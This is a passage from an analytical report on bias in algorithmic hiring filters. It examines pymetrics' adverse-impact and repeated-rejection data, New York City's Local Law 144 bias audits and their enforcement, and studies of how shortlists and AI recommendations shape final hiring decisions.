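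Even a correct average can make a serious gap look small. The 82 positions received about a quarter of Black applicants' applications, so a 29-point gap at those positions amounts to only 7.5 points across all their applications. If the other positions had no gap, the overall rates would be 52.5% and 60%, a ratio of 0.88.

Stanford HAI gives a different illustration, in which a tool favours Black applicants for warehouse jobs and disfavours them for finance jobs, so the two gaps cancel out. Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, told Smith (2026), in *Q&A*, that they found roughly this pattern. But strong reversals must have been rare, because only four positions showed adverse impact against White applicants. Dilution alone can explain why the pooled figures look acceptable.

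Testing each position separately also has a drawback, because many positions have too few applicants for the test to detect any but a very large gap. In the example, job A's gap is statistically significant, with a $z$ of 3.6, but job B's $z$ is only 1.8, so B would not be flagged even though its ratio is identical. A vendor's auditor therefore needs both the separate results and a properly weighted average. New York City, by contrast, appears to tell auditors in its official guidance to merge the data of different employers.

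### Whether the gaps are due to chance

When researchers run hundreds of tests, some gaps will look significant by chance. If 772 positions had no real gap, about 19 would still show a gap against Black applicants with a $z$ of at least 1.96. Bommasani and colleagues therefore used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which is designed to keep false alarms below 5% of the flagged results on average.

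The correction uses each position's p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that is no greater than its rank times 0.05/772. That position and all those ranked before it count as significant. The threshold for the hundredth-smallest p-value, for instance, is about 0.0065. The correction reduces the number of positions showing adverse impact from 136 to 82 for Black applicants and from 75 to 47 for Asian applicants.

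The correction doesn't remove another effect of chance. The comparison group at each position is whichever group did best there, and with more groups, the luckiest one tends to be further ahead of the rest. White applicants had an average ratio of 0.96 when grouped by race alone, but when applicants were grouped by both race and sex, White men had 0.92 and White women 0.91. White men and White women can't both have been treated worse than White applicants as a whole, so the standard of comparison must have risen. For the same reason, the share of Black women's applications that went to positions with adverse impact (44%) is hard to compare with the share for Black applicants overall (26%).

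But luck of this kind can't explain most of the 82 positions. Hispanic applicants sent nearly as many applications as Black applicants, yet the same test found adverse impact against them in only six positions. For sex alone, the test found 17 positions that disadvantaged women and one that disadvantaged men.

### Possible causes, and missing data on race

The models were not given names, schools or addresses, so the gaps must come from differences in how people played. Bana guesses that some behaviour in the games acts as a proxy for race. For example, someone living at the poverty line may treat risk differently from someone who has never gone hungry. The employees used as training examples were also probably not very diverse. The researchers tested neither explanation and say they have no causal evidence.

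The gaps were more common in some occupations. Adverse impact against Black applicants appeared in 16 of 115 positions in business and finance and 8 of 48 in computing and mathematics, but in only 2 of 64 in sales. This pattern might help identify the cause, but half of all applications were for positions without an occupation code.

Bommasani and colleagues had no data on job performance, so they couldn't tell whether a low score predicted poor work. They also couldn't see which other models pymetrics might have used. Without this information, the records aren't enough to determine whether the gaps were unlawful.

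About 60% of applicants gave no race, partly because employers decided whether pymetrics could ask. The researchers expect that they undercounted the harm, since they left out positions with too little data and affected people who didn't state their race. They probably did undercount the people affected, but the percentages could be too high or too low, because people who state their race may differ from those who don't.

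Some positions may also fall outside US law. Only 16% of applicants gave the United States as their country, though more than half gave no country. The American racial categories may not suit applicants elsewhere.

### Counting people who were never recommended

Bommasani and colleagues then measured how often pymetrics recommended a person for none of the positions they applied to. This happened to 10% of the 35,712 people who applied to exactly four positions. It happened to 4% of the 522 people who applied to ten, so the widely quoted 4% represents only about 21 people.

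A string of rejections can be bad luck, so the researchers compared these rates with a baseline in which all decisions are independent. If position $j$ recommends a share $s_j$ of its applicants, a person who applies to the set of positions $S_i$ would be rejected by all of them with probability

$$\prod_{j \in S_i} (1-s_j)$$

If three positions recommend 60%, 50% and 40% of their applicants and their decisions are independent, the chance of being rejected by all three is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 12%. The baseline averages this probability over everyone who sent the same number of applications. The researchers call it Poisson-binomial, after the distribution of the number of successes in independent trials with different chances. In effect, it replaces one person's applications with applications from several strangers, one for each position.

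If every position rejected 42% of its applicants, roughly the average in the records, the baseline would be about 3% for people who applied to four positions and 0.02% for people who applied to ten. The exact baseline depends on which positions people chose. The observed rate was higher than the baseline for every number of applications, and the overall difference was far too large to be chance.

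Part of the excess arises because the same model gives the same applicant the same score. The researchers found 42 models that served more than one employer, so someone could apply to two companies and be scored identically by the same model, though few applicants were. But the 1,746 positions used only 555 models, so an employer must often have used one model for several positions. The published rates count positions and don't separate repeat applications to one company from applications to different companies. Some of the excess may therefore come from people who applied to several positions at one employer and were screened by the same model each time.

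The records also cover only a small part of most job searches. Over the four years, 84% of applicants applied to just one pymetrics position, and the data don't show where else they applied. Someone whom pymetrics never recommended may have found work through an employer that didn't use it. Lichtenberg reports that Kathleen Creel, another of the researchers, told the Financial Times that a dominant vendor's flaws can spread across a sector. That concern applies more to a vendor such as HireVue, since over 60% of the Fortune 100 used its algorithms in 2023. The pymetrics records show how one vendor's models agree with each other, but not how many people that agreement keeps out of work.

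### Replaying the models on the same people

The people who received no recommendations may have applied for unsuitable jobs. Pymetrics' models always give the same score for the same gameplay, so the researchers could check how applicants would have done with the models for other jobs. They drew 1,000 applicants at random and asked pymetrics to run them through every applicable model, which produced results for 939 people and 495 models. Even the least successful person received recommendations from 52 models, or 11%.

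Nobody applies for every job, so the researchers also built a more realistic range of choices. For each person, they took the models that had assessed that person and added every model that shared at least one applicant with those models. This raised the average number of models per person from 1.23 to 145. They then drew a fixed number of models from each person's range and counted the people whom none of the drawn models recommended.

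If the decisions were independent, that share would drop below 0.1% after 10 applications, but in the simulation it took 25. A typical applicant doesn't necessarily need that many, because a small number of people whom few models recommend can keep the overall share above 0.1%. Someone whom half of the models recommend would almost never be rejected 25 times in a row, while someone whom only 11% recommend has about a 6% chance of it.

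This exercise wouldn't work with every filter. Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?*, a July 2026 investigation of two recruitment platforms, found that the same algorithm gave identical CVs different scores on different attempts. Such inconsistency would give a rejected applicant another chance elsewhere, but the score would also partly reflect luck.

### How independent employers could produce the same pattern

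Bommasani and colleagues attribute the excess rejections to reliance on one vendor. But if some people are less suitable for most of these jobs, even employers that don't share a vendor will tend to reject the same applicants. The researchers had no measure of applicants' quality, which they acknowledge limits their finding about repeated rejection.

Suppose 84% of applicants have a 33% chance of rejection at any position, and the other 16% have an 87% chance. Employers share no software and decide independently of one another. The overall rejection rate is again 42%.

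| | Everyone has the same chance | Two kinds of applicant | Pymetrics records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected by all of four positions | 3% | 10% | 10% |
| Rejected by all of ten positions | 0.02% | 4% | 4% |

The published rates are therefore compatible with a market that has no shared vendor. The numbers used here were chosen to fit those rates, so they are not evidence that applicants really divide this way.

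Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) prove in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that such an explanation always exists. Any pattern of agreement could arise from independent decisions, given some set of hidden differences between the cases. Their paper is about AI models in general and doesn't discuss pymetrics. In one experiment, they examined 72 language models' answers to 14,042 exam questions. Most of the apparent excess agreement disappeared once they accounted for some questions being harder than others, and in some cases it became slightly negative.

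They also show how this adjustment can go too far. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, these seemed to have no excess agreement, because the method took the similar models' shared mistakes as evidence that the questions were difficult. The excess appeared as they added models from other developers. The same problem could arise if researchers estimated each applicant's suitability from pymetrics scores alone. They would mistake any error common to the pymetrics models for a weakness in the applicant. Jo and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which kinds of agreement to treat as normal, then checking whether the conclusion holds under several reasonable choices.

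People's decisions about when to stop applying could also distort the observed rates. Suppose employers independently reject 42% of applicants, and everyone they reject applies once more, but only half of the people they recommend do so. Then 25% of the people with two applications have two rejections, compared with a baseline of 18%. If people instead gave up after a rejection, the observed rate would be too low. The simulation avoids this problem because the researchers set the number of applications, and the same people still tended to fail. So the models' decisions are correlated, but the correlation could come from shared errors, real differences in suitability, or both.

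### Earlier evidence on shared failures

The baseline comes from earlier work by much of the same team. In *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023) examined commercial systems that recognised facial expressions, spoken commands or the sentiment of a text. On each of eleven datasets, they measured how often three companies' systems all got the same item wrong. In one test of spoken digits, the systems had error rates of 22%, 26% and 47%. If their errors had been independent, all three would have failed on 2.7% of the recordings, but they all failed on 12.9%.

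Improving one system did little to correct the errors that all three shared. On average, only 10% of a system's improvements were on items that the other two systems got wrong, although such items made up 27% of the errors it could have corrected.

Toups and colleagues chose independence as the baseline because what counts as a difficult case depends on who is judging it. They also fitted a model with easy and hard items, which matched the data only if about a quarter of the items were roughly 3.5 times as error-prone as average. They consider this extreme but conclude that difficulty is part of the explanation.

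The paper's medical example weakens the idea that this pattern is specific to algorithms. On 656 images of skin lesions, two dermatologists misjudged the same images more often than they would have if their errors were independent, and the excess was larger than for two AI models. Human recruiters who assess the same real applicants may also agree more often than independence would predict.

But the AI models' shared errors varied by skin tone. Both models failed together 8.2 percentage points more often than the baseline predicted for the darkest skin, and 1.5 points less often for the lightest. The dermatologists showed no significant difference. In hiring, this kind of unequal correlation could disadvantage a group, as in Castera and colleagues' model. Bommasani and colleagues report the rate of repeated rejection only for all applicants together, so their results don't show whether pymetrics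 had this effect.

### The comparison with invented applicants

To support their baseline, Bommasani and colleagues applied it to Kline and colleagues' experiment with invented applications. Few of those applications were identical, so the researchers treated those with the same first name, race, sex, age group and a few other traits as coming from one "applicant". The baseline predicted that 6.4% of applicants with ten applications would hear from nobody, and 3.2% did. Across all numbers of applications, the results did not differ significantly from independence in a statistical test.

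They take this as evidence that the excess in the pymetrics data may be a distinctive feature of centralised screening. But Kline and colleagues designed their applications to be equally appealing, which removes the lasting differences in quality that would make real employers agree. The grouping can also treat applications with different work histories as one person's, which pushes the results further towards independence. In terms of the earlier example, the experiment contains only one kind of applicant, so its result would be close to the baseline whether or not real applicants come in two kinds.

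The experiment suggests that companies had no strong shared reaction to the traits that defined each group, such as a particular first name. It can't show how often unconnected employers would reject the same real person.

A better comparison would have pymetrics and an unrelated vendor or group of recruiters assess the same real applicants for similar jobs. Suppose one pymetrics model rejects 42% of applicants overall, but 65% of those whom another pymetrics model has rejected. Suppose an unrelated assessor also rejects 42% overall, but 55% of that same rejected group. Then 13 points of the 23-point increase would appear even without a shared vendor, and the other 10 would be specific to pymetrics. The unrelated assessor might still share some of pymetrics' errors, so the 13 points might not all reflect real differences in suitability.

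Researchers could also use the 330-day rule to compare pairs of applications that reused one set of game results with pairs in which the applicant had played again. If outcomes agreed much less after a new session, even after allowing for the longer time between those applications, a single good or bad performance would explain part of the correlation.

Neither comparison would solve the selective-labels problem. Employers could reduce it by following Bana's advice to regularly let a random subset of applicants past the filter and see how they fare.

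### Replies, and access to vendors' data

Neither pymetrics nor its owner, Harver, seems to have responded publicly to the findings. Harver didn't respond to Lichtenberg's request for comment, and Marketplace's *AI hiring tools can be biased, new study finds* reports that its journalists couldn't reach pymetrics. The criticisms by Jo and colleagues and by Hedden and Raghavan address monoculture in general, not this study.

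The results would be difficult to check independently. Pymetrics provided the data voluntarily, under an agreement that ran until the end of 2025. The researchers had to delete the data within 24 hours of the agreement's expiry and couldn't share it without the company's consent. A team that wanted to separate applications by employer, or test the effect of the 330-day rule, would need a new agreement.

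The terms protected the researchers' independence. Pymetrics had 30 days to review a draft and could demand the removal of confidential information, but it couldn't block publication. If the findings were negative, the company could start to correct the problems and have its efforts described in the article, though the published version describes none.

Few vendors offer even this much access. Brookings' *Challenges for mitigating bias in algorithmic hiring*, which draws on a study of 18 vendors, reports that the industry rarely discloses its methods. Bommasani and colleagues worry that their results will discourage other companies from sharing data. They suggest that legislators consider requiring access, as the European Union does for online platforms with at least 45 million users in the EU. A rule that covered several vendors could also let researchers see whether applicants rejected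 by one vendor do better with another, if their records could be linked anonymously across companies.

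## Audits required by law or commissioned by vendors

Researchers could study pymetrics' records only because the company agreed to share them. New York City requires employers to publish some figures whether or not the vendor agrees. Under *Local Law 144 of 2021*, which took effect in July 2023, an employer may not use certain hiring filters unless an independent auditor has compared their results by sex and race within the past year. The public can see the audit's ratios but not the records used to calculate them.

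### Which filters the law covers

The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) contains most of the detail. The first condition is that the tool must produce a prediction or a classification, and a computer must have chosen at least some of the inputs or their weights. A model that scores résumés meets this condition, but a recruiter's list of knock-out questions and software that only transcribes interviews do not.

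The second condition is that the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule a conclusion reached in another way. For example, an employer might add up a filter's score, an interview rating and a rating of work history. The filter needs an audit if its score counts for 40% and the others for 30% each, but not if each counts for a third, even though the model and most decisions would be the same.

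Employers decide whether they meet this condition. The lawyer Reid Skibell told Law360 that an employer can in effect opt out by deciding that the law doesn't apply to it. The rule also defines a candidate as someone who has applied for a specific job, so software that finds people and invites them to apply isn't covered.

The auditor can't have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, and during the audit can't work for the employer or vendor or hold a financial interest in either. But the client chooses the auditor. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules also let auditors decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The required calculations need only a spreadsheet of outcomes, so an auditor can complete them without examining the model.

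### Ratios for people selected

For a filter that advances or rejects people, the auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. A full table has 23 ratios. These rows come from an example in the city's rule, which uses invented figures for a résumé filter.

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
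| Men | 1,390 | 667 | 48% | 1.00 |
| Women | 1,181 | 555 | 47% | 0.98 |
| White | 797 | 412 | 52% | 1.00 |
| Black | 390 | 170 | 44% | 0.84 |
| White men | 412 | 215 | 52.2% | 1.00 |
| Black men | 226 | 95 | 42.0% | 0.81 |
| Native American or Alaska Native women | 17 | 7 | 41.2% | 0.79 |

The ratio of 0.84 for Black applicants is above four-fifths, but the difference in selection rates has a $z$ of about 2.6, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The rule doesn't require a significance test, so a reader would have to calculate this from the counts. In the full example, only the ratio for Native American women is below 0.8. It is based on 17 people and would have been 0.90 if one more of them had advanced.

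Chance alone can produce low ratios when a table compares so many small groups. If a filter advances half of all applicants at random, and each of the 14 combined groups has 100 members, the least selected group will typically have a ratio of about 0.7. With 1,000 members in each group, the ratio will be about 0.9. Many unbiased filters would therefore fail a legal requirement that every ratio exceed 0.8, unless the requirement also accounted for chance.

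The auditor may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. In the city's example, the auditor could leave out the ratios for three combined groups, including the one with a ratio of 0.79. The published summary must still give the reason, the size of the group and its selection rate, so anyone can calculate the missing ratio. The 2% threshold is a poor guide to whether a ratio is reliable. In an audit of 100,000 applications, a group of 1,900 is large enough for a precise comparison, but the auditor could still leave out its ratio.

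### Ratios for scores

Some filters give each applicant a score and leave the cutoff to the employer. For these, the auditor replaces the selection rate with a scoring rate:

$$\text{scoring rate of group } g = \frac{\text{members of } g \text{ who score above the overall median}}{\text{all members of } g}$$

The impact ratio is the share of a group that scores above the median, divided by the same share for the highest-scoring group. The rule's second example is a "culture fit" score for 168 people. In it, 54.3% of the men and 44.7% of the women score above the median, so the women's impact ratio is 0.82. When groups are defined by both sex and race or ethnicity, the share is 75% for Hispanic men and 25% for Asian women, which gives Asian women a ratio of 0.33.

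Using the median lets an auditor assess a score without knowing any employer's cutoff. But an employer with thousands of applicants doesn't interview the top half. Suppose men's and women's scores follow bell curves with the same median, with a standard deviation of 10 for men and 8 for women. Half of each group scores above the median, so the published ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 1. If the employer interviews only people who score at least 15 points above the median, 6.7% of the men and 3.0% of the women get an interview, and the ratio at that cutoff is about 0.45.

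### Data, publication and the missing pass mark

The audit should use historical data from real applications, which can come from several employers that use the same tool. An employer may rely on such a pooled audit if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool. Pooling can hide a gap in a single job, as the pymetrics records showed, and the rule doesn't require separate results for each job. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* adds that an audit may leave out certain periods if the summary discloses this.

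When there is too little historical data for a statistically significant audit, the auditor can use test data and explain where it came from. The rule doesn't set a standard for how closely test applicants must resemble real ones.

Auditors must also report how many people they left out because their race or sex was unknown. In the résumé example, that is 250 people, about 9% of everyone the tool assessed. The share can be far higher in practice, as it was in the pymetrics records.

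The employer must post the summary on the jobs section of its website before using the filter and keep it there for at least six months after the last use. It must also give applicants who live in the city at least ten business days' notice and tell them how to request an alternative process, though it doesn't have to provide one.

Local Law 144 sets no pass mark. An employer could publish the ratio of 0.33 and keep using the filter without breaking this law, although it might be breaking other discrimination laws. The law penalises a missing audit, summary or notice with fines of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

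### What employers posted

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students search for audits the way a job seeker might. The search took place in autumn 2023, a few months after the law took effect. Each student spent up to 30 minutes per employer on its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed profiles. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit report, 13 had posted a notice to applicants, and 11 had posted both. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted a report.

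The sample consisted mostly of employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about warehouse or restaurant work. It may overstate how many employers posted audits, because the researchers drew it from a list to which they had added employers they already knew had posted them. The count of notices is probably too low, because the students didn't apply for jobs and so couldn't see notices sent by email.

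The other 373 employers may have been following the law. Some may not use a filter, and others may use one in a way the law doesn't cover. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer was required to have one. When they wrote to employers, 26 replied, and 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York.

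Several employers had posted the same report as their vendor, which left 13 distinct reports. Wright and colleagues argue that each employer should publish its own. But the city's notice allows several employers to rely on one audit if they contribute any data they have, so sharing a report isn't in itself a violation.

The reports contained 386 impact ratios, of which nine (2%) were below 0.8. That share is surprisingly low, even considering that the most selected group in every comparison has a ratio of 1 by definition. Those groups account for three of the 23 ratios in a full table.

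Large samples could explain part of it, since an audit that pools many thousands of applications produces few low ratios by chance. Selective publication could explain more. In a companion study by Groves and colleagues, auditors said that in their experience many tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule. Several had clients who paid for an audit of a tool the law covered and then declined to post the audit. Wright and colleagues found one employer that had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though they couldn't establish why.

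Selective publication can greatly change the results the public sees. Suppose 60 of 100 audits find a low ratio, and employers publish all 40 of the clean audits but only three of the others. The public then sees 43 audits, 93% of them clean. The auditors' accounts don't establish the true share of audits with low ratios, because they are second-hand and people may be more likely to remember the bad cases. But they do mean that the published ratios can't be treated as typical of hiring filters in New York.

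Employers have a financial reason to hold back a bad result. Wright and colleagues calculate that breaking the law every day for a year would cost at most $547,500, if each day counts as one violation. A published ratio below 0.8 could become evidence in a discrimination lawsuit that costs far more.

### How the city enforced the law

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had relied mainly on complaints and, according to Hoodline (2026), had received only two about these tools.

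The low number of complaints doesn't show that employers were complying. An applicant who never learns that a filter was involved has no reason to complain, and one who does complain may not reach the right office. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the test calls the Comptroller's staff made to the city's 311 hotline never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that one test caller was told to take the complaint to the employer accused of breaking the law.

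The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and the public posting. Researchers or the American Civil Liberties Union had already listed all of these companies as having published an audit. The comparison therefore shows how carefully the department read audits, but doesn't cover employers that hadn't published one.

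Part of the explanation is that the council gave the job to an agency with no background in the subject. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), the department's then commissioner told the council that it was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources to make up for this. The city's technology office could have helped, but the Comptroller found that the department hadn't consulted it when judging potential violations.

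The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. Timko and Schmidt, whose employer sells audits of this kind, report that the department fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations and partly accepted another. It agreed to fix how it handles complaints, review audits more thoroughly and watch for missed annual deadlines. It declined to investigate why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or to fully investigate the violations the Comptroller had identified. The changes it accepted should improve its checks on employers that publish audits but would do much less to find employers that wrongly publish nothing.

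Enforcement may have become stricter in 2026 under a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has gained money, staff and a research division, and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. In October, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* said Levine's approach to AI emphasises enforcing existing laws. Neither article mentions a penalty under Local Law 144. The council has also passed *Local Law 25 of 2026*, which orders a study of how automated employment tools affect employees. Hoodline describes a bill for a city AI office that would take complaints online.

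### Audits that vendors commission

Some vendors commissioned audits before any law required them. In *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (2021), the computer scientist Christo Wilson and colleagues examined pymetrics' software, including its source code, and confirmed the company's adjustments in seven models. Pymetrics paid for the audit, and its co-founder Frida Polli co-wrote the paper.

The audit went deeper than New York's law requires because it covered how the models were built. Yet Bommasani and colleagues later found adverse impact against Black applicants at 10.6% of the positions they could test. Both results can be true because a developer can only adjust a model using the people in its own data, and real applicants for a particular job may play the games differently.

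Seven models are also too few to reliably find an uncommon problem. If 10.6% of models had adverse impact and an auditor picked seven at random, the chance that none of them had it would be 46%. The auditor would need 27 models for a 95% chance of including at least one with adverse impact. These are rough estimates because they treat models and positions as interchangeable, which they aren't quite.

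An audit can also leave out impact ratios by race, the result that readers most want. Wright and colleagues found none in the audit posted by the property company Lendlease, which was done by Holistic AI, a firm that sells such audits. DLA Piper advises employers not to assume that an audit from their vendor satisfies the law.

Auditors have also criticised the minimum requirements. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, reviewed audits published under the New York law while building software to automate them. They question the reliability of the data, the choice of metrics and the selection of groups included in the audits. Their company, Eticas, would gain from stricter rules, but the worked examples above support the concern about metrics.

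### Duties in other places

Other governments have mostly regulated how employers and vendors manage hiring filters, without requiring them to publish ratios. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 classes software as high-risk if it filters applications or evaluates candidates. Vendors must examine their training data for possible bias, keep technical documentation and design the software so that people can oversee it. Vendors of recruitment tools can assess their own compliance. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest.

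Colorado passed a law in 2024 that called for annual impact assessments of high-risk systems, including those used in hiring. The legislature later postponed its start from February to June 2026. California's regulations, in force since October 2025, don't require an audit, but they make an employer's testing for bias, or its failure to test, relevant in discrimination lawsuits. They also require employers to keep records of automated decisions for four years. Employers therefore have a reason to test but don't have to publish the results. PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026) describes the state's rules for employers as increasingly complex.

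In the United Kingdom, the data-protection regulator has examined vendors itself. In a 2024 report on AI recruitment tools, it made almost 300 recommendations. It found that some tools let recruiters filter out people with certain protected characteristics, and that some guessed applicants' gender and ethnicity from their names. A table of impact ratios wouldn't necessarily reveal either practice. The vendors had agreed to take part, so the findings may not represent the market.

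### What a published ratio is good for

Wright and colleagues partly defend the law. They think it is most likely to change the industry by making employers measure what their tools do, discuss the results and consider whether they need the tools at all. The company that stopped using them in New York is an example, though nobody knows whether its human recruiters are any fairer.

Defenders can also reply that even a crude published figure gives outsiders a starting point for an investigation. The Comptroller's staff found their 17 potential violations by reading documents that employers had posted because of the law. A ratio of 0.6 gives a journalist or regulator a good reason to ask whether the filter measures anything the job requires, though it doesn't prove discrimination.

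Comparing employers is harder, because the ratio also depends on how strict each employer is and on who applied. No one collects the reports in one place, and the students in Wright and colleagues' study looked through an average of 19 pages searching for each one. Wright and colleagues suggest a common format and a public repository. They would also apply the law to any tool that reduces applicants' data to a score or ranking, however the employer claims to use it, and require employers to report the results of the alternative human process. Applicants could use those results to judge whether avoiding the filter is worthwhile.

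### People and outcomes outside the audit

New York's audit covers sex, race and ethnicity, but not age or disability. A model that rejected everyone over 55 could still have perfect impact ratios. Disability would be hard to add because disabilities vary so much that a filter could treat disabled applicants well on average and still exclude everyone who, for example, can't use a mouse quickly.

The audit also covers only people who applied, so it misses anyone the employer discouraged from applying. The required notice might change who applies. Wright and colleagues cite research in which equal-opportunity statements reduced applications from minority job seekers, though a notice about software could have a different effect.

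A pooled audit comes closest to showing how employers' decisions combine, because the vendor's data can include the same person's applications to several companies. But the auditor counts each application separately, so one person rejected by five employers looks the same as five people rejected once each. Two employers can both have perfect ratios even if one group is much more likely to be rejected by both.

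If the vendor can recognise repeat applicants, as pymetrics could, the auditor could count the people who applied to at least two employers and were rejected by all of them, broken down by group and by number of applications. This would be the only figure in the audit that describes applicants' results across employers. It would leave out applications to employers outside the vendor's data, and it wouldn't show whether the rejected people found work elsewhere.

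## Studies that follow applicants from filter to hire

A recruiter or manager usually chooses among the applicants a filter advances, so the effect of a fairer or more accurate filter on hiring depends partly on those choices.

### Why an equal shortlist may barely change hiring

Some companies want as many women as men on their shortlists, even for jobs that far fewer women apply for. In *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity*, Parasurama and Ipeirotis (2025) studied how much this changes who gets hired.

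Their model has two stages. A filter scores all applicants and advances equal numbers of men and women, so its cutoff is lower for women if fewer of them apply. A manager then scores everyone on the shortlist and hires those above a cutoff that is the same for men and women. Men and women have the same distribution of scores at both stages, and the manager is unbiased. The result depends on $\theta$, the correlation between the filter's scores and the manager's.

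Suppose 700 men and 300 women apply, the filter shortlists the top 50 of each, and the manager hires ten people from the shortlist. If $\theta = 0$, the manager's opinion is unrelated to the filter's score. The shortlisted men and women then look equally good to the manager, and on average five of the ten hires are women. If $\theta = 1$, the manager ranks applicants exactly as the filter does and hires the filter's top ten, of whom on average only three are women. Those ten would have been shortlisted anyway, so the rule of shortlisting equal numbers gets more women interviewed but doesn't change who is hired.

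Between these limits, the rule has a partial effect. The 50 men are the top 7% of male applicants and the 50 women are the top 17% of female applicants, so the women's filter scores are lower on average. The more the manager agrees with the filter, the more of that difference carries over into the manager's scores. At $\theta = 0.43$, about four of the ten hires are women. A company that saw women go from half of the shortlist to 40% of hires might blame its managers, although in the model the managers treat men and women identically.

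Parasurama and Ipeirotis studied records of 799,108 applications for 3,608 jobs at eight US technology companies. The average job drew 233 applicants, of whom 36 passed the initial screening, seven passed the first interview and two received offers. The records contain decisions but no scores, so the researchers trained one model to predict who would pass the screening and another to predict who would pass the first interview, and used the predictions as scores. The average correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.43. It was higher in finance (0.49) and engineering (0.45) than in legal and public-relations jobs (0.35), perhaps because technical skills are easier to judge from a résumé than social ones.

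They then simulated an equal shortlist for jobs in which women were a minority of applicants.

| Jobs | Women among applicants | Women on the shortlist | Women after the first interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 31% | 50% | 41% |
| Engineering and technical | 23% | 50% | 36% |
| Finance and accounting | 35% | 50% | 45% |
| Customer service | 38% | 50% | 47% |

The last column comes from the model, not from companies that tried the rule. It may understate the effect of an equal shortlist, because both sets of scores are predicted from résumés and job descriptions and leave out whatever the manager learned in the interview. That information would make the manager's real opinion less similar to the filter's score, which would make an equal shortlist more effective.

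### A filter that complements the manager

A filter that agrees closely with the manager also adds little information. Suppose the filter's scores and the manager's scores each have a correlation of 0.5 with worker quality. If the two scores are independent, together they can explain 50% of the variation in quality. At $\theta = 0.43$ they can explain 35%, and if they are identical, only 25%. Parasurama and Ipeirotis prove that when filter and manager are equally accurate, the average quality of hires falls as $\theta$ rises. An employer choosing between two equally accurate filters should therefore buy the one that agrees less with its managers, whereas training a filter on managers' past decisions makes it agree with them more.

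Their complementary filter uses one predictor for an applicant's quality and another for the manager's opinion. It shortlists equal numbers of men and women with high predicted quality, while keeping the two groups' average predicted opinion scores as close as possible. The manager is then more likely to choose the women on the shortlist.

Of the seven filters they simulated, this one led to the most women being hired, with little loss of quality. Equalising error rates between men and women made almost no difference. Equalising selection rates, which would give a perfect impact ratio, slightly reduced the number of women hired, because women in these records had passed the initial screening at a higher rate than men.

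The simulation gives the complementary filter an advantage, because the simulated manager used the same predicted scores that the filter had used to build the shortlist. With a real manager, the filter would have to rely on a fairly weak prediction of the manager's opinions. Given one candidate who passed the first interview and one who failed, the model ranked the one who passed higher 68% of the time. The records had no measure of job performance, so the researchers generated artificial quality scores.

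Real managers may also judge people differently once they know about the rule. Parasurama and Ipeirotis cite research in which affirmative-action programmes led colleagues to see members of the favoured group as less competent. In the United States, a lower cutoff for women could face a legal challenge as unequal treatment.

### What reviewers do with a recommendation

In the two-stage model, the manager judges applicants without seeing the filter's scores. Many real reviewers see a score or recommendation, which can influence them.

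*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 528 online participants in the United States. For each job, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Four of the candidates were qualified. Two of these were White, and the other two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the version. The fifth candidate was clearly unqualified. All the candidates were men, and independent raters had judged the qualified ones about equally good. Anyone who chose three qualified candidates therefore had to favour one group.

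The researchers simulated the AI recommendations, which let them control the bias. The moderate bias towards White candidates matched the average bias towards résumés with White names in three real embedding models. These are the results for well-paid jobs.

| Recommendations | How often the AI favoured White candidates | How often participants chose more White candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
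| Balanced | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Extreme bias towards White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias against White candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Extreme bias against White candidates | 0% | 9% |

Participants reproduced moderate bias in the recommendations almost exactly and resisted extreme bias only slightly. Some followed the recommendations even though they rated them as poor. Taking a test of unconscious racial associations beforehand seemed to make participants about 13% more likely to choose candidates who didn't fit the stereotype for the job, but no individual comparison was statistically significant.

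Participants could easily justify following the AI's advice, because the four qualified candidates were about equally good and participants might assume the AI had noticed something useful. A recruiter who can see that the recommended candidate is weaker might resist more. Few participants were probably professional recruiters, although those with more hiring experience didn't behave noticeably differently.

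If an employer uses an equal shortlist, this kind of deference would push $\theta$ towards 1 and undo much of the rule's effect. Hiding the filter's scores from the manager would help keep the manager's judgement independent.

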